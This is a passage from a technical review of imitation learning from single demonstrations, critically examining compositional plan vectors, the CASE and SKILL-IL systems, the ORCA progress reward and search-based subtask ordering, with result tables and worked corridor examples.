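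Other systems preserve the order of the steps by treating the recording as a sequence. The robot in *Annotation-Free One-Shot Imitation Learning for Multi-Step Manipulation Tasks* (2025) splits a demonstration into consecutive subtasks and replays the recorded motions of each. These systems can reproduce motions that leave no visible change, but they follow the expert's order even when the task doesn't require it.

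### The 2019 experiments

For Craft World, Devin and colleagues generated 40,000 pairs of demonstrations with a planner, adding 10% noise to its actions and discarding failed runs. Each training task involved two to four skills according to the paper's main text, but one to four according to the results caption. They tested the agents on references with 4, 8 and 16 skills and allowed 160, 280 and 550 steps respectively, three times the planner's average.

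They also tested the arithmetic directly by adding the vectors of two separate demonstrations and giving the agent the sum as its reference. The agent succeeded if it completed both tasks. None of the systems had been trained on such sums.

The comparison systems included task-embedded control networks (the method of James and colleagues) and a "naïve" network with no vectors to subtract. The naïve network received four images, showing the start and end of the reference and the start and current state of the agent's run. Another version used a fixed reference vector, as James and colleagues did, but didn't scale it to length 1. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the success rate, in per cent, over three training runs.

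| System | 4 skills | 8 skills | 16 skills | 1 + 1 | 2 + 2 | 4 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve network | 29 ± 2 | 9 ± 2 | 7 ± 2 | 29 ± 10 | 24 ± 5 | 5 ± 2 |
| Task-embedded control network | 49 ± 11 | 17 ± 7 | 7 ± 6 | 59 ± 11 | 43 ± 11 | 29 ± 23 |
| Fixed vector, unscaled, with pair loss | 64 ± 1 | 31 ± 1 | 18 ± 2 | 55 ± 3 | 53 ± 8 | 21 ± 2 |
| Plan vectors, cloning loss only | 51 ± 8 | 19 ± 5 | 9 ± 2 | 31 ± 16 | 30 ± 15 | 5 ± 2 |
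| Plan vectors with pair loss | 68 ± 11 | 44 ± 14 | 31 ± 13 | 2 ± 3 | 1 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 |
| Plan vectors with homomorphism loss | 63 ± 3 | 35 ± 5 | 27 ± 8 | 71 ± 8 | 60 ± 11 | 26 ± 14 |
| Plan vectors with both | 73 ± 2 | 40 ± 3 | 28 ± 6 | 76 ± 3 | 64 ± 6 | 30 ± 10 |

The full system succeeded on 73% of tasks with 4 skills, 40% with 8 and 28% with 16, compared with 49%, 17% and 7% for task-embedded control networks. When Devin and colleagues added two vectors that each represented one skill, the agent did both skills 76% of the time.

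The subtraction explains only part of the lead over task-embedded control networks. An unscaled fixed vector with the pair loss reached 64%, 31% and 18%, closing more than half of the gap at every length. One likely reason is that a vector scaled to length 1 is poorly suited to storing how often a subtask occurs. The unscaled version also measured distance differently in its pair loss, so the scaling may not be the whole explanation. In the published reviews of *Compositional Plan Vectors* (NeurIPS 2019), the conference version of the paper, one reviewer had asked how much of the advantage was due to the scaling.

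Subtraction was not enough by itself, either. Plan vectors trained with only the cloning loss scored 31% on the sum of two one-skill vectors, about the same as the naïve network. In Craft World, the arithmetic worked well only when the homomorphism loss explicitly trained the encoder to add.

The result was different in the robot simulation, which had an arm, four coloured cubes and a box with a lid. The skills were placing a cube in a corner, stacking it on another cube and placing it in the box. The systems trained on 180,000 recordings with one or two skills each. When given the sum of two one-skill vectors, the system with plan vectors and only the cloning loss succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 22% for fixed vectors trained the same way. The full system succeeded 56% of the time, about the same as its 54% when a single demonstration showed both skills.

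Addition may have been easier in this simulation because the system received the coordinates of six objects instead of an image, and changes in coordinates already add up. Fixed vectors were at least as good at following a single demonstration. With the homomorphism loss, they succeeded on 92% of one-skill and 59% of two-skill tasks, but on only 24% of the sums. All these figures come from each system's best point in training, so they are probably somewhat too high.

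One NeurIPS reviewer found the experiments "slightly thin" and wanted a more complex task and a discussion of where the method would fail. The revision included a third environment, and the reviewer raised the paper's score. The published appendix describes a small test in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the video game *Doom*, in which an agent with a first-person view had to visit waypoints. All the systems did well when they followed one demonstration. On the sum of two demonstrations with two waypoints each, plan vectors succeeded 64% of the time, the naïve network 2%, and task-embedded control networks 0%.

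That is the largest advantage in the paper, but it is hard to interpret. An agent that visits one waypoint and then another ends up at the second, so the last frame wouldn't show the visit to the first unless something in the observation recorded it. The appendix doesn't explain how the encoder got this information.

### Do the vectors really add up?

Devin and colleagues concluded that plan vectors generalise to tasks longer than those in training. The drop in success from 73% to 28% doesn't necessarily count against this, because longer tasks offer more chances to fail. If an agent completes each skill with a probability of 92.4%, independently of the others, it will finish 73% of four-skill tasks, 53% of eight-skill tasks and 28% of sixteen-skill tasks. The observed rates were 73%, 40% and 28%, so only the eight-skill rate was lower than this simple model predicts.

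Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the same reasoning to much newer AI agents. If every step has the same risk of ending the attempt, the success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. An agent that combined skills perfectly but carried them out imperfectly would therefore succeed much less often on longer tasks.

An agent that did not combine skills at all would show the same kind of decline. Task-embedded control networks scored 49% on four skills. Fitted to that score, the same model predicts 24% on eight skills and 6% on sixteen, and the networks scored 17% and 7%. The shape of the decline is therefore poor evidence for or against composition.

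Longer tasks may also differ from short ones in other ways. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot separate a risk that changes during a task from differences between the tasks. A result in Craft World suggests such differences. Judging by its four-skill score, the naïve network should have finished fewer than 1% of sixteen-skill tasks, but it finished 7%. Perhaps a sixteen-skill task uses so many of the objects on the map that an agent can sometimes succeed by doing everything it can.

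The version with only the pair loss had the highest average scores on eight and sixteen skills, although its results varied a lot between training runs. It almost always failed when the reference was a sum of two vectors. An agent can therefore cope with longer demonstrations even if its vectors do not combine by addition.

A constant offset would produce this pattern. If the encoder added (7, 7) to every vector in the cube example, including the one for having done nothing, "red out" would become (10, 8), "yellow in" would become (8, 9), and a demonstration of both would become (11, 10). Once the agent had removed the red cube, the difference would still be correct, (11, 10) − (10, 8) = (1, 2), because the offset cancels. But the sum of two separate demonstrations contains the offset twice. At the start of the run, the policy would receive (18, 17) − (7, 7) = (11, 10) instead of the (4,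 3) it was trained on.

The homomorphism loss penalises such an offset, since it appears twice in the sum of two parts and only once in the whole. An offset could explain the failure, though Devin and colleagues did not measure this. It also fits the robot simulation, where plan vectors trained with only the pair loss succeeded on 42% of two-skill demonstrations and 7% of sums.

A fairer test of addition compares tasks with the same number of skills. With the full system, the agent succeeded on 73% of four-skill tasks when given one demonstration and 64% when given the sum of two demonstrations' vectors. For eight skills, the rates were 40% and 30%. Adding vectors lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points in both cases, so they seem to compose, but imperfectly. The 76% success rate for two added skills is less impressive because most training tasks contained more than two skills.

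Fixed vectors can be added too. Without scaling and with the pair loss, their success rate fell from 64% on one four-skill demonstration to 53% on the sum of two, a similar drop. Plan vectors clearly did better on sums of two one-skill demonstrations, where the best fixed-vector version reached 60%. On sums of two four-skill demonstrations, plan vectors averaged 30% and task-embedded control networks 29%, but the latter's results varied so much over three training runs that the comparison means little. The evidence that plan vectors have an advantage is therefore good for short combinations but weak for long ones.

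In *SKILL-IL*, Bian, Mendez and Hadfield (2022) trained plan vectors again as a comparison for their own system, using 50,000 samples with one to three subtasks each. Success rates were 72%, 37% and 22% on 4, 8 and 16 skills, and 73%, 58% and 20% on the three kinds of sum. These are close to the original figures, even though the training tasks were shorter.

Bian and colleagues also found a lower rate in the paper that introduced nearby subgoals, where they kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks. Plan vectors succeeded on an average of 39% of tasks with two to eight parts, while the original results suggest a rate somewhere between 40% and 73% or higher. The separation of tasks may not be the only cause, because the two papers also used different training data. But the four-skill tests of 2019 drew on the same range of tasks as the training, so they are a weak test of new combinations.

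### Composition since 2019

Later researchers have tried to get real robots to combine learned tasks without subtracting vectors. *Temporal Representation Alignment* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trains an encoder to give similar vectors to states that occur near each other in time. The vector of a distant goal then resembles the vectors of the states on the way to it. A policy that has learned to reach those intermediate states can therefore start toward the distant goal without a list of subtasks or a record of what it has finished. On 13 tasks with a real robot arm, such as putting all the food items into a bowl, adding this training loss improved performance on new combinations by more than 40%.

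Under fairly strong assumptions, Myers and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the policy's actions can get on longer tasks. The average squared error, which can't exceed 1, grows by at most 0.25 on tasks up to twice as long as those in training, and by at most 0.625 on tasks up to four times as long. An increase that large could easily ruin a task, so the theorem gives little assurance that the policy will work on long ones.

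New combinations of steps remain difficult for imitation learning in 2026. The position paper *Beyond Mimicry* (2026) calls an understanding of how behaviours combine "conspicuously absent" from the modern field. *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026) tested a real robot on 13 tasks made of two to five steps. A policy trained on instructions for whole tasks did well on combinations from its training and much worse on new ones. The robot handled new combinations better when it carried out one step at a time and had practised each step from a wider range of starting situations. A robot that has only practised putting a cube into an open, empty box may fail if the previous step left the lid leaning against the side.

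## Nearby subgoals and the separation of task from place

At the start of a sixteen-skill task, a plan-vector agent receives a difference vector that covers all sixteen skills, although only one or two affect its next few moves. In 2022 Bian and colleagues argued that information about the other skills distracts the policy from its current subtask. They built two systems that keep the arithmetic of plan vectors but change its inputs. CASE (Compositional Adaptive Subgoal Estimation) sets the goal at a point slightly ahead in the reference trajectory instead of at its end. SKILL-IL (Skill and Knowledge Independent Latent Learning) splits the vector into separate parts for the task and the surroundings.

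### Aiming a few steps ahead

CASE picks a *waypoint*, a frame of the reference slightly ahead of the agent's own progress. Let the reference have T steps and the agent's own run N steps. At step t, CASE finds the frame p that lies the same percentage of the way through the reference, so that p/T = t/N. It then adds a fixed number of steps, k, to get the waypoint I = p + k. The policy receives the current image and

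W = g(U_t, U_N) − g(R_I, R_T)

where g is the encoder, U_t and U_N are the current and final images of the agent's run, and R_I and R_T are the waypoint and final images of the reference. The first vector represents everything the agent still has to do, and the second everything the expert still had to do after the waypoint. Suppose the task is to chop a tree, build a house and make bread, and the waypoint comes just after the expert's tree falls. An agent that has done nothing yet gets "chop, build, bake" minus "build, bake", which leaves "chop".

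If the vectors add up perfectly, there is a second way to compute W. Both runs contain the same subtasks, so

g(U_0, U_t) + g(U_t, U_N) = g(R_0, R_I) + g(R_I, R_T)

and therefore W = g(R_0, R_I) − g(U_0, U_t). This is the expert's progress up to the waypoint minus the agent's progress so far, and it doesn't involve the agent's final image U_N. In principle the subtraction could work without that image. In practice Bian and colleagues supply it, both in training and in testing, and it has a large effect on their results.

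CASE replaced an earlier idea, which Bian (2022) describes in *Multi-Task Autonomy For Robotics*, a doctoral thesis that covers both systems. The idea was to adjust all the vectors of a run until they satisfied Sincov's equation for every set of three states. A run with 100 states has 161,700 such equations, and solving them at every step took too much memory and time.

### When the percentages mislead

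Matching percentages works if each subtask takes up the same share of both runs, but this is often false when the layouts differ. In an example from Bian's thesis, chopping a tree takes 10 steps in the reference and building a house takes 5, while in the agent's layout each takes 15. At step 6 of 30, the agent is 20% of the way through, which corresponds to step 3 of 15 in the reference. With k = 4, the waypoint is step 7, where the expert is still chopping the tree. At step 14, the agent is also still chopping, but its waypoint is step 11, where the expert has started building the house.

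Overshooting like this is fairly harmless. As Bian and colleagues point out, any later frame also shows the current subtask completed, so W still includes the chopping.

A waypoint that lags behind the agent's progress is worse. Suppose chopping takes 15 steps and building takes 5 in the reference, while in the agent's layout chopping takes 5 and building takes 15. From step 5 to step 10, the agent has already chopped its tree, but the waypoint shows a moment before the expert's tree fell. If the vectors were perfectly additive, W would then represent minus one chopped tree, and no action in Craft World can restore a tree.

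The same thing happens if the agent does the subtasks in a different order. If the expert made bread and then chopped a tree, while the agent chopped first because its tree was closer, the halfway waypoint gives the target "bread minus tree". Bian and colleagues state that subtasks may be done in any order, and their training pairs probably included such mismatches, so the policy may have learned to handle them. Still, a target that follows the expert's timing also partly reflects the expert's order.

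N also poses a practical problem, because it is the length of the agent's own run, which nobody knows until the run is over. The description of the method doesn't include a substitute.

Bian and colleagues tried several values of k, the number of steps ahead in the reference at which the waypoint is set, and averaged eight trials for each. Success was highest at k = 4 and lowest and most variable at 2 and 3. At k = 1 it was middling and varied least. They suspect that these differences arise because subtasks vary in length. For example, if an axe is 10 steps away in the agent's layout but 2 steps away in the reference, a waypoint 3 steps ahead comes after the expert has picked it up. But this doesn't explain why looking 4 steps ahead works better than looking 2 or 3 ahead. The results are a poor guide to choosing k in another environment, and Bian and colleagues suggest that a future system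 should adapt k during the run.

### How much the final image contributes

For the main test, Bian and colleagues trained each system on 150,000 episodes of two to eight subtasks and tested it on tasks not in the training set.

| System | Has an image of its own final state | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Plan vectors | No | 0.392 |
| Plan vectors with the true end goal | Yes | 0.647 |
| CASE, without the current image or the two extra losses | Yes | 0.641 |
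| CASE with the current image | Yes | 0.676 |
| CASE with the current image and both losses | Yes | 0.687 |

The extra losses are the homomorphism and pair losses from the original plan vectors. The paper's abstract, including the version Bian and colleagues presented at a robotics conference in 2024, describes the result as a 30% improvement over earlier work. The full system leads plan vectors by 29.5 percentage points, but plan vectors gain 25.5 of those points when they are given the true end goal, so the waypoints can account for only about 4. That advantage is small but probably real, given standard deviations of about 1.5 points.

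The improved plan-vector system used an image of the end goal instead of a reference trajectory and completed about 65% of unseen tasks. CASE used both and completed about 69%. Most of CASE's success therefore comes from reaching a state it was shown, and the experiment provides little evidence that it can infer a goal from a trajectory.

Waypoints may help more on longer tasks. Bian and colleagues found that waypoints outperformed the improved plan vectors by 3 to 4 points on tasks with two to four subtasks, and by more on longer tasks. According to Bian's thesis, the lead roughly doubled on tasks with two to eight subtasks. That would make it 6 to 8 points, but the averages in the table cover the same range and differ by only 4 points.

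### Tracking progress without a clock

CASE uses elapsed time to measure progress. *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video* (Huey, Wang et al., 2025) examines what goes wrong when a demonstration pauses or speeds up. Its agents practise one task by reinforcement learning rather than doing a new task on sight, and the reward measures how well each attempt matches a single video.

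Earlier rewards of this kind compared individual frames. *Optimal transport* pairs the frames of the two runs to minimize their total difference. It ignores order, so an agent that visits the subgoals backwards can earn the same reward as one that visits them in the right order. *Dynamic time warping* keeps the order but lets any number of frames match one subgoal, so an agent can wait at an early subgoal for most of the run. TemporalOT compares frames only if they occur at about the same time in both runs. This assumes the agent and the expert work at the same pace, much as CASE assumes they progress in proportion.

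Huey and colleagues' own reward, ORCA, scores whether the agent has covered the video's frames in order, however long it took. Let P(t, j) be the probability that the agent is at frame j at step t, which shrinks as the agent's current image becomes less like that frame. Let C(t, j) be the probability that the agent has covered frames 1 to j in order by step t. At each step, ORCA sets C(t, j) to the larger of its previous value, C(t − 1, j), and the product of C(t, j − 1) and P(t, j), so the agent keeps its credit for a frame after moving on. The reward at step t is C for the second-to-last frame times P for the last one, so the agent has to stay at the last frame to keep earning it.

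Suppose a video has three frames: holding the axe (A), tree felled (B) and house built (C). Let P be 0.9 for the frame that matches the agent's situation and 0.1 for the others.

| What the agent does | Reward at its last step |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.729 |
| A, A, A, B, C | 0.729 |
| B, A, C | 0.081 |
| C only | 0.009 |

Waiting at A delays the final reward without reducing it, so an agent with limited time still earns more by moving on. Doing things in the wrong order reduces the reward by almost 90%.

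Huey and colleagues tested this on ten simulated robot-arm tasks. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. On a scale where the expert scores 1, agents trained with ORCA averaged 0.50, compared with 0.11 for TemporalOT, 0.04 for optimal transport and 0.01 for time warping. These three frame-matching methods were weak baselines, since a simple rule that counts a subgoal as done when the agent gets close enough scored 0.16.

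Timing was still useful when it was reliable. ORCA agents, which used the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training, averaged 0.57 with videos at normal speed, compared with 0.33 for agents that used only the ORCA reward. In one task the arm had to pick up a stick and push a bottle with it. An agent without the TemporalOT phase pushed the bottle directly, because being near the stick had already earned it partial credit for the earlier frames.

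ORCA ignores the expert's timing but requires the agent to follow the expert's order. That suits an assembly job in which each part holds the next. In Craft World, ORCA would penalise an agent for making bread before chopping a tree, even if the order made no difference. Huey and colleagues also note that the agent will fail if the video includes a subgoal it can't physically reach.

Both ways of keeping pace are still in use. In *Learning Adaptable Dexterous Skills via Hybrid Dexterous Mimicking* (2026), a simulated hand aims at the reference frame a fixed number of steps ahead of the current time step, and training ends the attempt if the hand strays too far. The controller in *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026) receives its next target from the reference only after it has reached the current one. *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*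 (2026) uses the ORCA formula to judge which of two stretches of behaviour made more progress, a comparison that would otherwise require a person.

*Grana* (2026) measures progress by subtasks instead of time. A robot that has finished six of nine subtasks and half of the seventh scores 6.5/9, whether the seventh takes two seconds or two minutes. This would avoid the problem of unequal lengths in CASE, but a person has to list the subtasks in order.

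*RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates the expert's plan from the robot's progress more strictly. The robot stores the reference video in one memory before it starts and keeps it fixed during the run. After every step, it updates a second memory with what it saw and did. On five simulated tasks from its training set, the robot succeeded 71.5% of the time with only the reference memory and 73.0% with a single memory for both the reference and its progress. Two separate memories raised this to 82.0%, and to 89.5% when the robot read the reference first and used the result to look up its own progress. Ma and colleagues suggest that in a shared memory, new observations interfere with the stored plan.

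The benefit of better tracking is clear only for familiar tasks, where the robot can already interpret the plan it is following. On five tasks outside its training, it averaged an 11.5% success rate, about half that of the best competing system, and most of its successes came from a single task, folding a box.

### Splitting the vector

SKILL-IL separates information about the task from information about the place. The original plan vectors relied on the pair loss to keep out details of the map. Bian and colleagues keep a version of that loss but also reserve part of the vector for the map. They call the part for the task *skill* and the part for the surroundings *knowledge*, and in Craft World each gets half of the vector. They give the analogy of a person who can cycle to work and drive to the shop, and so can also drive to work and cycle to the shop.

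The technique comes from *Gated Variational AutoEncoders* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2019). An autoencoder has an encoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which redraws the image from that list. Vowels and colleagues give the encoder one image and train the decoder to draw a different one that shares a known property. For example, the two images might show shapes of the same size in different positions. Only the size of the first shape helps the decoder draw the second, so the list has to encode size.

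Training normally computes a *gradient*, which specifies how each part of the network should change to reduce the error, and passes it back from the decoder to the encoder through the whole list of numbers the encoder produces. In a gated autoencoder, the gradient passes only through the section of the list reserved for the property the pair shares. The decoder still uses every section to produce its output.

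Bian and colleagues train SKILL-IL on two sets of paired recordings. In the skill set, both recordings show the same subtasks on different maps, and the gradient passes only through the skill half of the vector. In the knowledge set, the recordings show different subtasks on the same map, and the gradient passes only through the knowledge half. If a pair shares both the task and the map, the gradient passes through both halves. As before, the policy always receives the current image and the difference between two complete vectors.

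This takes more supervision than the original plan vectors, which needed only pairs that shared a task. It also needs recordings of different tasks on the same map. A simulator can produce these with no extra effort, but in a real kitchen a person would have to put everything back between recordings.

Bian and colleagues also vary the weights of the losses. They say that predicting the expert's actions should get more weight on skill pairs, and redrawing the scene more weight on knowledge pairs. Their printed formula does the reverse, so anyone rebuilding the system would have to decide which version was intended.

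### How complete is the separation?

To test the split, Bian and colleagues froze the trained network and trained a small second network, or *probe*, to identify which of six task labels applied from one half of the vector. On 500 vectors the probe had not seen, it was right 99.2% of the time with the skill half and 12.7% with the knowledge half. Guessing would be right about 16.7% of the time if the six labels were equally common.

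They could not run the same test for the map, because there was no fixed set of layouts to identify. Instead, they trained a decoder on each half to reconstruct the scene. The error was about 300 times lower with the knowledge half than with the skill half. The images decoded from the skill half looked nothing like the real scene.

In Bian's thesis, the knowledge vectors still form clusters by task when plotted in three dimensions. This contradicts the conclusion that all the information about the task is now in the skill half. The surroundings themselves give a clue to the task, because a map for building a house, for example, has to contain the materials for one. The probe's failure shows only that this probe did not find such clues.

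The two halves clearly specialise, but they aren't independent. In another test, Bian joined the skill half from one recording to the knowledge half from another and had the decoder draw the result. If the separation were complete, the image would show the map of the recording that supplied the knowledge half. Instead, it mixed features of both maps and resembled neither very closely. Bian takes this to mean that the skill half still contains some information about the map, though the decoder may also have done badly because it had never received such a mixture in training.

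### Success and speed

Bian and colleagues compared SKILL-IL with plan vectors they trained on the same 50,000 samples. They added the vectors of two separate demonstrations, as in the original tests.

| Test | Success, plan vectors (%) | Success, SKILL-IL (%) | Steps, plan vectors | Steps, SKILL-IL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 skills | 71.8 | 61.3 | 83.3 | 63.3 |
| 8 skills | 37.3 | 37.5 | 142.8 | 132.7 |
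| 16 skills | 22.0 | 20.0 | 295.8 | 277.8 |
| 1 + 1 | 73.0 | 80.0 | 69.3 | 53.3 |
| 2 + 2 | 58.0 | 55.0 | 270.2 | 103.1 |
| 4 + 4 | 20.0 | 26.3 | 379.8 | 198.1 |

The SKILL-IL paper reports that its method does better on both success rate and run length in most cases. Its runs are shorter in all six tests, but its success rate is higher in three and lower in three. The paper highlights the relative gain of about 30% in success rate on 4 + 4, from 20.0% to 26.3%. In the original experiments, plan-vector results on that test varied by more than this between training runs, so the gain could easily be chance.

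The step counts appear to cover only successful runs, since the table has no count for a simpler system that never succeeded on the two longer sums. If so, a system that fails on the hard tasks would look fast because only its runs on easier tasks are counted. This could explain part of the difference on 4 skills, where SKILL-IL succeeded less often, but it can't easily explain the result on 4 + 4, where SKILL-IL succeeded more often in about half the steps.

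A separate comparison, in which SKILL-IL's runs averaged only about 20 steps, was much more favourable. Plan vectors succeeded 65% of the time, as did SKILL-IL without the current image. With the image, SKILL-IL succeeded 84% of the time. Its success rate rose to 89% when the encoder stopped adding random variation to its vectors, and to 94% with the varying loss weights.

The last of these changes raised success by five points, although the agent agreed with the expert's actions slightly less often (70.6%, down from 70.9%). Bian's thesis suggests that the agent may have begun to outperform the expert. A simpler explanation is that many moves on a grid are equally good. An agent that goes up and then left reaches the same square as an expert who goes left and then up, but disagrees with the expert on the way.

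Bian and colleagues also tested SKILL-IL on navigation, using floor plans of real places. With a larger share of the vector for knowledge, it reached its target 98.0% of the time, compared with 94.6% for their earlier system. Success fell to 84% when skill had a larger share, as one might expect in a task that depends mostly on knowing the map. They then ran it on a small wheeled robot, which reached its targets in several locations, but they give no success rate.

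### Free to choose the order

Bian and colleagues present the lack of a prescribed order as an advantage of SKILL-IL. The agent receives its objectives only implicitly, through recordings, and they say this leaves it free to do the subtasks in whatever way suits the map. The design allows this because SKILL-IL subtracts the agent's progress from the whole task and has no waypoint that ties the agent to the expert's timing. But they measured only success, run length and agreement with the expert's actions, so their results don't show whether the agent used that freedom well.

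In the thesis, Bian attributes the system's poor results on long tasks to the same freedom. Success fell from 55.0% at 2 + 2 to 26.3% at 4 + 4, and Bian suspects that the agent ignores how subtasks depend on one another, for example by trying to build a house before it has any logs. But ordinary mistakes could produce nearly the same decline. If every skill carried the same risk of failure, a 55.0% success rate on four skills would imply about 30% on eight. By the same calculation, SKILL-IL's 61.3% on four skills for single demonstrations would imply 37.6% on eight, and the observed rate was 37.5%.

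## How the agent chooses its own order

A plan vector represents the subtasks that remain but not their order, so the agent still has to choose which one to do first. This choice can depend on the rules of the world, patterns in the agent's training data, or the layout of the current map.

The rules sometimes fix the order of tasks. On a map without logs, for example, the agent must chop a tree before building a house. But it can usually chop a tree, make bread and break a rock in any of the six possible orders.

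When several orders would work, a cloned policy tends to order subtasks the way the planner that made its training data did. *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) formally states the ideal case, in which the policy matches the planner's action probabilities exactly. If the planner did subtasks in a random order, the agent would learn to choose at random too. Devin and colleagues say only that a planning algorithm generated their demonstrations. Bian and colleagues used greedy search, which they say ensures an optimal solution. But greedy search usually means taking whichever next step looks best, which doesn't guarantee the shortest route through several subtasks.

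If the planner took the layout into account, the agent may learn to do so as well. Suppose the map is a single corridor with numbered squares. The agent stands at 0, an axe is at 1, a tree is at 2, a hammer is at −6, and a rock is at −8. The agent has to chop the tree and break the rock, and it can carry only one tool at a time.

| Order | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Tree first | 1 to the axe, 1 to the tree, 8 back to the hammer, 2 to the rock | 12 |
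| Rock first | 6 to the hammer, 2 to the rock, 9 back to the axe, 1 to the tree | 18 |

Picking up and dropping tools adds the same three actions to both totals. Suppose the expert in the reference broke the rock first, perhaps because a hammer was nearby on that map. In the corridor, an agent that repeats the expert's order wastes six steps, and one that chooses its order at random wastes three on average.

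### May reorder, does reorder, reorders well

The plan-vector papers support only the claim that such an agent may change the order, not that it does change it or that the new order is better.

That claim is true by design, but the last image of the reference can reveal the expert's order because it shows where the expert stopped. In a task with two parts, an expert standing where the rock used to be must have broken the rock last. A network could learn to use this clue if the two experts in each training pair tended to follow the same order.

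To show that the agent reorders subtasks, a researcher would have to compare their order in the reference with their order in the agent's own run. Neither Devin and colleagues nor Bian and colleagues report this comparison. To show that the agent reorders them well, a researcher would also need the length of the shortest route across all possible orders. Success rates can't replace that measurement. Devin and colleagues allowed three times the planner's average number of steps. A similar limit in the corridor would be 36 steps, so an agent that took 18 steps instead of 12 would still pass.

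SKILL-IL's shorter episodes are the closest evidence that an agent chooses a good order. But the averages probably exclude failed runs, and an agent can also shorten a run by taking a more direct path between objects, without changing the order. A fairer comparison would use only maps that both systems completed, and would separate the steps saved by a better order from those saved within each subtask.

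### Telling planning from habit

Moving the tree in the corridor from 2 to 12, with everything else left in place, can separate several explanations of an agent's behaviour. The axe is still the nearest tool, but breaking the rock first is now the shorter option, at 28 steps instead of 32. Suppose the agent receives the same rock-first reference on both maps.

| How the agent chooses | Steps with the tree at 2 | Steps with the tree at 12 |
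|---|---|---|
| Copies the expert's order | 18 | 28 |
| Goes to the nearest tool first | 12 | 32 |
| Picks an order at random | 15 on average | 30 on average |
| Takes the shortest complete route | 12 | 28 |

Both maps are necessary to tell whether an agent plans. On the original map, an agent that always goes to the nearest tool looks just like one that plans, and on the changed map, so does an agent that copies the expert.

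Even an agent that gets both maps right may not be planning. In a corridor like this one, "finish the nearer end first" always gives the shortest route, and a network could learn that rule without predicting anything. A stronger test would use many pairs of maps with walls and more than two subtasks. The maps in each pair would differ only in one distant detail that reverses the best first move. The researcher could also change a map halfway through a run to see whether the agent revises its choice.

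Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, ran tests of this kind, but with routes and chess moves instead of subtasks. They trained image and video generators to imitate solvers by drawing the next move on a picture of the map or board. In one test, the agent stood between two mirror-image corridors, and a single wall 1 to 12 squares down one corridor determined which way it should go. Every map had a twin with the wall on the other side, so a model that ignored the wall would be right half the time.

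A model trained to draw only the first move chose correctly 99.4% of the time when the wall was one square away, 92.8% at two squares and 57.8% at three. From five squares onward, it performed at chance. A second model, trained on the same 40,000 maps for the same number of steps, learned to draw the next eight moves of the route. It was almost always right when the wall was up to eight squares away, and right 91.6% of the time at twelve. When the extra moves in the training pictures wandered off the route, they did not help with walls five or more squares away.

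The model that drew only the first move also got every test fork right after eight times as many training steps. A network can therefore learn to take distant features into account by imitating single moves, but it may learn a short-sighted habit first. Devin et al. and Bian et al. also trained their policies to predict only the next action, so their agents may well order subtasks in a short-sighted way.

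Razlighi and colleagues also changed 250 maps during a run, placing a wall on the square the agent was about to enter. Some squares on these maps carried a higher penalty to cross. A model that chose a new action after every move took a remaining route with the lowest total penalty 91.9% of the time, about as often as on the same maps without the wall. A model that followed moves planned in advance walked into the wall every time. Plan-vector agents also choose a new action at every step, so they could in principle change their order partway through a task.

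### Searching over subgoals

A program can also choose an order by explicit search. It uses a model of the world to work out where different sequences of actions lead, then picks the shortest one that completes the task. In the corridor, it would compare the 12-step and 18-step routes and take the 12-step one. Because the search is part of the program, an observer doesn't need to infer from its behaviour whether it planned.

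*Learning Rational Subgoals from Demonstrations and Instructions* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2023) combines search with learning from demonstrations. Each recording comes with a short description, such as "collect wood then craft boat", but no marks showing where one part ends and the next begins. For each term in the descriptions, the system learns a classifier for whether a situation satisfies that subgoal. It uses inverse planning's assumption that experts mostly choose efficient actions, and looks for classifiers that make the recorded actions sensible.

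The descriptions can contain "then", "or" and "and". A run satisfies "A and B" if it completes both in either order, so a person can deliberately leave the order open. The search optimises the whole task instead of each part separately, so the agent can collect wood for a boat, mine some gold on the way, and craft the boat afterwards.

Leaving the order open makes the search larger. For every possible next subgoal, the program has to consider every set of other subgoals it might already have finished. With n subgoals joined by "and", there are n × 2^(n−1) combinations, which is 4 for two subgoals, 32 for four and 524,288 for sixteen.

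Luo and colleagues tested the system in Crafting World, a grid world similar to Craft World but with 26 basic tasks. On 12 new combinations of tasks, it succeeded 97.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for behavioural cloning. On combinations from the training data, the rates were 99.6% and 11.2%. The comparison favours search because only the search program had an exact model of what each action does. Luo and colleagues measured success and search effort but not route length, so the main reason to think their system orders subtasks well is how the algorithm works.

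Sometimes a person names only the final goal, such as a boat, and the program has to find the intermediate steps. To guide this search, Luo and colleagues counted how often each subgoal came before each of the others in the demonstrations. The program first tries sequences that fit these counts. On tasks with four or five subgoals, it needed to examine 4,311 situations to reach a 70% success rate, while a search without subgoals needed 19,220. Searching over subgoals without the counts was slower than searching without subgoals, probably because the program wasted time on unreasonable sequences. However, the counts do not distinguish required orders from habitual ones. If experts usually collected wood before stone for no reason, the program would still try that order first.

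*Zero-shot Imitation Learning by Latent Topology Mapping* (Jacobson and Xue, 2026) presents ZALT, a system that plans without task descriptions or a ready-made model of the world. ZALT looks for *hubs*, situations where several demonstrations meet or part ways. It trains policies to travel from one hub to the next and a network to predict the next hub from those already visited. For a new task, it searches for a chain of hubs that leads to the goal.

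This search prefers likely routes to short ones. The cost of adding a hub h to a route is

new cost = max(old cost, −log P(h | hubs visited so far)) + a small penalty

so a route is roughly as good as its least likely link. Suppose that in layouts like the corridor, 80% of the experts went for the hammer first and 20% for the axe. The costs of those links are 0.22 and 1.61. If every other link is more certain, ZALT will break the rock first and take 18 steps, unless the penalty for extra hubs outweighs the difference. It plans explicitly, but the experts' habits still influence the order it chooses.

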